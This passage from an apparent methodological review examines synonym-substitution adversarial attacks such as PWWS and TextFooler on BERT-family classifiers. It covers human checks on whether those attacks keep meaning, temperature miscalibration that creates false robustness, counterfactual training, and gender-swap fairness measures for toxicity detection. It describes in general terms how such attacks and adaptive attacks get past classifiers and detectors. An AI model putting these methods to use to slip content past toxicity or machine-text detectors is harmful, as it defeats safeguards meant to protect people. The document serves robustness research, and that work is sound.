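Readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the original reviews, so only disagreement above that rate can be attributed to an attack. The increase was 14 percentage points for PWWS and about three for TextFooler, and the TextFooler increase was not statistically significant. TextFooler's texts looked unnatural but mostly kept their label, so they are a fairer test of a sentiment classifier than PWWS's texts. The study didn't cover toxicity, where replacing an insult with a milder word could easily make a comment acceptable.

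Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a much harsher verdict. They showed workers individual replacements in context and asked whether each preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 13% of PWWS's averaged more than 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is valid. If q is the share of valid replacements and they are independent, an attack that changes n words is valid with probability qⁿ. For the numbers of words that Song and colleagues allowed, this gives:

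| Words changed | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96 to 99% of successful attacks on BERT did not preserve the meaning of the text. Their estimate averages over the number of words that the attacks actually changed.

The two studies are compatible because they use different standards. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" or "silly" changes the meaning a little, but a favourable review usually stays favourable. Checking meaning is still useful, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking readers directly whether the changes preserve it, because many researchers had only asked how similar two texts were. For a classifier, though, it matters more whether the correct label stays the same, so Hauser and colleagues' estimate overstates how many of the classifier's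 changed predictions were reasonable.

They also showed how much PWWS depends on loose synonyms. On Yelp, it succeeded against BERT 92% of the time. When they required each substitute to be at least moderately similar to the original word, the rate fell to 33%. On news articles, it fell from 65% to 16%.

Substitution attacks are easier to justify as a test when a change of wording can't alter the correct label. For example, a machine-written text is still machine-written after a program replaces some of its words. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect such texts after a known set of attacks. The two best teams detected 97.7% of the texts overall, but synonym and paraphrase attacks remained difficult even though the teams had the code that generated the attacks.

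### Robustness that comes from overconfidence

A classifier can also resist an attack because its probabilities give the attacker too little information. PWWS and TextFooler choose words based on how much the probability changes. If the probability hardly changes until the predicted label does, these methods can't identify which replacements bring them closer to success.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by dividing a trained classifier's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before softmax converts them into probabilities.

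Suppose the score for positive is 3 higher than the score for negative, and replacing a word reduces the difference to 2. At temperature T = 1, the probability of positive falls from 0.95 to 0.88, which shows that the word matters. At T = 0.1, the probability is 1 to eight decimal places both before and after the replacement. The predicted label is the same at either temperature, so changing T doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

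They tested this with DeBERTa, another variant of BERT, on the film sentences in MR. The table includes a model with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading changes to its word embeddings.

| Model | Accuracy on original texts | After TextFooler | After PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| The same model, with a low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% |
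| Adversarial training | 88.2% | 19.9% | 26.7% |

Raina and colleagues found that most of the apparent robustness from lowering the temperature disappeared when an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts the attack to the defence, rescaled the probabilities to make them informative again. Without this rescaling, lowering the temperature seemed to protect the model far better than adversarial training did. Some training procedures can create the same false robustness by accident, because they make a classifier extremely confident.

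Song and colleagues don't report how confident their classifiers were, and they didn't use an adaptive attack. Nothing in particular suggests that ACWG produces such extreme probabilities, but its extra training loss could change the classifier's confidence. Repeating the attacks after adjusting each classifier's temperature would be an easy way to check.

Some researchers aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no replacement from a fixed set can change a prediction. *S-GBT* (2026) is a recent example of this work. A guarantee avoids the problem of weak attacks, but it still depends on the list of permitted replacements. If the list allows "big" to replace "great", the classifier may have to ignore a real loss of praise to meet the guarantee.

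### Keeping a label and changing it

Even a perfect word-substitution attack would test only whether a classifier keeps its prediction when a synonym replaces a word, as when "wonderful" becomes "marvelous". Counterfactual training is also meant to make the classifier change its prediction when "wonderful" becomes "dreadful". Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. A classifier that calls every text positive never changes its prediction, so no attack can succeed against it, but it misclassifies every favourable review that an editor makes unfavourable. A classifier that relies entirely on "Spielberg" would also ignore both edits to "wonderful".

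Training on altered text can make a classifier more resistant to word-substitution attacks, even without counterfactual examples. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on copies of its training texts in which they had replaced important words with random related ones, without changing the labels. The TextFooler attack's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90% to 30%, while accuracy on the original reviews stayed at about 97%.

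This matters for ACWG because its training includes a copy of each text in which about half the words outside the selected groups are masked. Training on these copies may explain some of its resistance to attack, even if the word groups contribute nothing. The ablation study didn't test this because it measured cross-domain accuracy, not resistance to attack.

In the complementary test, Choi and colleagues trained C2L on about 1,700 original IMDB reviews and tested it on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion. The figures are averages over three runs, with the reported spread.

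| Method | Original reviews | Human-revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.6% ± 2.1 | 89.3% ± 2.0 |
| SSMBA | 90.5% ± 0.6 | 90.0% ± 1.4 |
| C2L | 91.3% ± 1.4 | 92.6% ± 1.3 |

C2L gained 3.3 points on the revised reviews and 0.7 on the originals. The larger gain on revised text is consistent with C2L increasing the classifier's use of label-deciding words. SSMBA also trains on altered copies, but it masks words at random and has a language model fill the gaps. It gained only 0.7 points on the revised reviews, so training on altered text probably doesn't explain most of C2L's improvement.

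The result is still modest. If the test used all 488 revised reviews in the collection, 3.3 points is about 16 reviews. Three training runs are also few, given how much their results varied. BERT had little room to improve, since it was only 1.3 points less accurate on revised reviews than on originals. On NLI pairs in which people had rewritten the premise, C2L raised accuracy only from 40.9% to 43.1%.

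Song and colleagues report no results for ACWG on human-revised text, although these reviews were publicly available and C2L was one of their baselines. Their label flipping rate can't replace those results, because it relies on a classifier's predictions rather than human judgment to determine whether ACWG's edits succeeded.

### Swapping gender words

The fairness test uses comments containing gender words from the Davidson and ToxicTweets test sets. Song and colleagues chose these two datasets because they are larger than the other toxicity datasets. They report three measures.

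The perturbation consistency rate, where higher is better, is the percentage of predictions that stay the same after gender words are swapped for their opposites, as when "She is a good girl" becomes "He is a good boy".

The other measures compare error rates on the original comments. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier calls toxic, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses. The false-positive gap is

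FPED = |FPR_male − FPR_all| + |FPR_female − FPR_all|

where FPR is the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags. The subscripts refer to comments that mention men, comments that mention women, and the whole test set. The false-negative gap, FNED, has the same form but uses the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Davidson, BERT | Davidson, ACWG | ToxicTweets, BERT | ToxicTweets, ACWG |
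|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions unchanged by a swap | 99.10% | 99.51% | 99.04% | 99.22% |
| False-positive gap | 0.0201 | 0.0116 | 0.0228 | 0.0181 |
| False-negative gap | 0.1441 | 0.0949 | 0.0406 | 0.0389 |

ACWG did better on every measure. On Davidson, the share of predictions that changed after a swap fell by almost half, from 0.90% to 0.49%, though BERT's predictions had rarely changed to begin with. The improvements on ToxicTweets were smaller.

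A classifier that gave every comment the same label would score perfectly on all three measures, so they mean little without accuracy. ACWG's accuracy was almost the same as BERT's on Davidson (96.3% and 96.5%) and slightly higher on ToxicTweets.

The false-negative gap on Davidson changes the most, but it compares the rates for men and women with the overall rate, not directly with each other. If a classifier misses 10% of toxic comments about men, 10% of those about women and 3% of all toxic comments, its error rates for the two groups are equal, yet its gap is 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14, close to BERT's actual figure. The sum equals the difference between the male and female rates only when the overall rate lies between them, and is larger otherwise. ACWG may therefore have reduced a difference between men and women, or it may have become better at detecting toxic comments that mention either.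 The separate error rates would show which happened, but Song and colleagues report only the sums.

They also don't give the number of comments behind each rate or the variation between training runs. Only about 17% of the Davidson comments are harmless, and only some of those contain a gender word. If there were 200 such comments for each gender, changing one prediction would change a group's false-positive rate by 0.005, more than half of the reported improvement in the false-positive gap.

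The tests compare ACWG only with plain BERT. There are no results for C2L, AGC or a version of ACWG that changes single words, so the improvement can't be credited to word groups. Any method that trains on altered copies might have had a similar effect.

Song and colleagues didn't test religious or ethnic terms, although their example of unfair toxicity detection is a sentence about Jews. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits suggest that BERT relies much more on those terms than on the swapped gender words, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

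Extending the swap test to these terms would not be enough, because swapping them can change the correct label. Wiegand and colleagues' collection would be more suitable because it contains both harmless sentences, which can be used to test for false alarms, and abusive ones, which can be used to check whether a method reduced false alarms only by missing more abuse.
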